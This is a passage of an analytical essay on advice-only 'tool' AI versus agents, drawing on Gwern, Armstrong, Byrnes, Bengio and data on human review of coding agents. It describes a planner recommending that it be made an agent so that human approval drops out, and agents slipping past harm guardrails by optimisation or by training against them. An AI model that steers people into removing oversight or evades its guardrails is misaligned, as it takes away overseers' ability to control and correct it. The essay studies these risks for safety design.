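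Gwern's history of advanced chess, in which a person and a chess program play as a team, illustrates how people can lose their role as software improves. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, he writes, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, including misclicks. But chess has a complete objective, so the human partner had no missing values to supply. A doctor or hospital manager may still have something to add after the software becomes better at the measured task.

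### Acting as a way to learn

Gwern's technical argument covers many kinds of action. While answering a question, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to focus on and how long to compute. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to learn from next, and another can choose the network's design. A system connected to the world can run experiments. Gwern points out that the methods that learn to control a machine can also learn to make these choices, so he expects the best agents to be better than the best tools even at prediction.

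For example, suppose a flood service takes 100 readings to estimate the combined average flow of two rivers. The flow of one has three times the standard deviation of the other's, so a single reading has a variance of 9 on the erratic river and 1 on the steady one. If the service takes 50 readings from each, the variance of its estimate is 0.2. If it notices the difference as it goes and takes 75 of the readings from the erratic river, the variance falls to 0.16. An equal split would need 125 readings to match that.

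Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. The agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, and it can do better wherever action helps. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless.

Much of this is compatible with advice-only AI. An adviser can choose what to concentrate on and how long to compute without acting on anything outside the machine. It can also ask the flood service's staff to take more readings from the erratic river, as Karnofsky suggested a tool should. The only disadvantage is that staff would collect the data more slowly than the AI could, which would matter for thousands of quick experiments but hardly at all for two rivers.

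The proof also compares systems by how well they achieve their objective. If the objective is incomplete, a better score can mean a worse result, as in the piano example. So the proof explains why buyers might prefer agents, but it doesn't show that agents would serve them better.

Gwern's examples include YouTube's recommender, because the company replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. The newer system still only recommends videos, so a developer can keep the promise to build an adviser while using the training methods that Gwern associates with agents.

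### When the best plan is to let the adviser act

An adviser may itself recommend that people let it act without their approval. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines a planner looking for the best way to reach a goal with its users' resources. Those resources include the planner, which may be smarter and faster than anyone on the staff. He argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the planner into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without making it explicit, by having the planner's software copied into another system or by getting people to consult the planner often and always follow its advice.

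Suppose the hospital manager's planner compares two ways of managing the waiting list. A clerk could make each change after the manager approves it, for £40,000 a year, or the planner's own software could make the changes overnight for £2,000. If the list ends up equally short, a score based on list length and cost ranks the software plan higher. The score doesn't include the value of the manager's chance to object, so approval counts only as an expense. The planner would rank the plans this way without any desire for power, and even with the kind of fixed, honest display that Karnofsky proposed.

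A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a planner can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can still turn the planner into an agent. He accepted that his example was a toy and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would be a much longer project.

Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. This gradual change requires no ingenuity from the adviser, and it is closer to what has happened in programming.

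### From suggested lines to delegated tasks

Early AI coding tools suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer pressed Tab to accept them. A coding agent takes on a whole task, edits files and runs commands. It often finishes by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. Cursor, which offers both, says it now has twice as many users of agents as of Tab suggestions, according to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's *The third era of AI software development*. Agents working on their own create 35 per cent of the company's internal pull requests.

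Cursor also cites a study in which firms merged 39 per cent more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default. Anthropic, which sells a competing agent, Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Both companies profit from this trend. None of these figures measures how carefully people check the agents' work.

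In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, independent researchers He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed one software company through the change, analysing 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal in the tenth month, by which time it was attributing about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI in its records.

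Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The table converts these shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
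| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore doing more reviews than ever, but nine times as many changes went through without a person seeing them. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The company's target counted merged pull requests and did not include review, so it did not reflect the loss.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These coarse measures would miss slow-growing defects. The company was keen on AI and did not limit its spending on it, so He and colleagues regard the productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

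### How users hand over approval

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. Watching can work well when a mistake is visible and easy to undo, but stepping in after the agent has sent an email is too late.

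By August, Anthropic had found that users approved 97 per cent of the permission requests they saw, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A high approval rate would be expected if most commands were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

In one coding study, 1,053 testers were hired without being told which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one request for permission displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

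The published counts also imply that the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against having people approve commands one at a time.

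On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier's approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) gives throughput as the reason, calling human review "the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It is not designed to stop an agent that builds the wrong thing inside that environment without doing damage. Users seem better at spotting this problem, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A person may therefore contribute more by judging one plan than by judging the 200 commands that carry it out. But the agent writes the description of the plan, and a person can judge the plan only as well as that description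 allows.

### Where people still decide

Programming may be a poor guide to other work, because programmers can usually undo a bad change and test code before anyone depends on it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Across the whole sample, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers did with the results.

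Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Liability can also do this by changing a firm's financial incentives. If a court made the firm in the earlier example pay the £700 that each mistake costs other people, the firm would lose £1,224 an hour by acting without review, and it would bring the reviewer back even if no law required a human decision. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the firm and prove it, and if the firm has enough money to pay.

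Some caution remains even where commercial pressure is strong. When Anthropic changed the default for individuals and teams, it made the change opt-in for large organisations for the time being, so that their administrators could review it. It still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. But according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the company opposes compulsory approval of every action, arguing that it would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

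### Would competition defeat oracles?

Steven Byrnes argues in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that Gwern has the problem of competition backwards. He assumes that researchers have already built a capable, honest oracle and asks whether people could agree to stop there.

Byrnes's main point is that an agreement not to build certain systems will be necessary whatever researchers build. A cautious agent will be less effective than a reckless one, just as an oracle is less effective than an agent, so there will always be a more powerful and more dangerous system that somebody has to refrain from building. If society must draw a line somewhere, Byrnes thinks oracles are a good place for it. A rule that the most general AI systems may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it, whereas a rule limiting an agent's impact would be vague from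 the start. A disgruntled employee could also remove an agent's restrictions easily. Turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, though Byrnes admits the barrier is probably not that high.

He adds that an oracle too weak for people's needs could advise them on building a stronger one, or on making a safe agent. He thereby accepts that advice-only AI may be a temporary stage.

Commenters on the post doubted that the rule would work. One predicted that a company with much to gain would insist that each upgrade was still narrow AI and so exempt. Another difficulty is that a firm whose staff approve everything unread would still comply with a rule about pixels. Byrnes offered the argument with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. His main point still holds despite these problems, because Gwern's argument explains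 why restraint is expensive for a firm acting alone, and Byrnes proposed restraining everyone together.

Another reply to Gwern is that advisers and agents may specialise instead of competing. Developers of the early chat assistants used nearly all their computing power to train a model to predict text from a fixed collection, and very little to turn it into an assistant. Agents built this way get most of their intelligence from a part that only predicts. This weakens Gwern's claim that acting is the route to intelligence, although developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. It doesn't affect his economic argument, because people would still want to connect the predictor to something that acts.

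### A predictor as part of an agent

Bengio now proposes to make that connection himself. He used to stress that Scientist AI's Predictor could serve as a safe oracle. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that agents are what people want and build, and he described two uses for the Predictor given that demand.

The first use is as a guardrail on agents that other companies have built. The system blocks an agent's actions, instead of its own answers, when the predicted risk of harm is too high. A guardrail as large as the agent would roughly double the cost of computing, but Bengio expects a smaller one to be enough because it only has to predict harm.

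In the second use, the Predictor becomes the base of a new agent. A program uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then chooses actions based on those estimates. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, noted that critics had once objected to the design because it seemed too easy to turn the oracle into an agent. Bengio answers that he can build the agent so that it keeps the oracle's safety guarantees.

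The danger Bengio is trying to avoid comes from searching through many options, as the hospital manager did with 1,000 plans, 20 of which would leave patients in pain. Suppose the guardrail blocks 19 of those 20. If the plan it misses also has the shortest predicted waiting list, an agent that picks the best-scoring plan will choose it every time, even though the guardrail catches 95 per cent of harmful plans. Bengio concedes that a guardrail is hopeless against a cleverer agent trained separately to get past it.

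He would therefore train the agent and the guardrail together, in a single network, so that the agent doesn't learn to favour actions for which the guardrail's estimate is uncertain. This should help when the guardrail can detect that its estimate might be wrong. It would not help if the safety goal, like the list of harms in the earlier design, left out untreated pain.

Bengio expects the agent to need about as much computing power as the most advanced systems, which LawZero cannot afford. According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero has raised about $35 million, and such an agent would cost billions. Bengio hopes small demonstrations will persuade companies or governments to pay. He believes firms take risks mainly because they fear falling behind, and that they would adopt a safer method if it didn't make their systems less capable.

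This concedes a lot to Gwern, because it gives up the hope that enough people will settle for advice. It also loses the chance for a person approving each plan to add a missing value during the review. Before Bengio's agent starts work, somebody has to write a safety goal broad enough to cover untreated pain.
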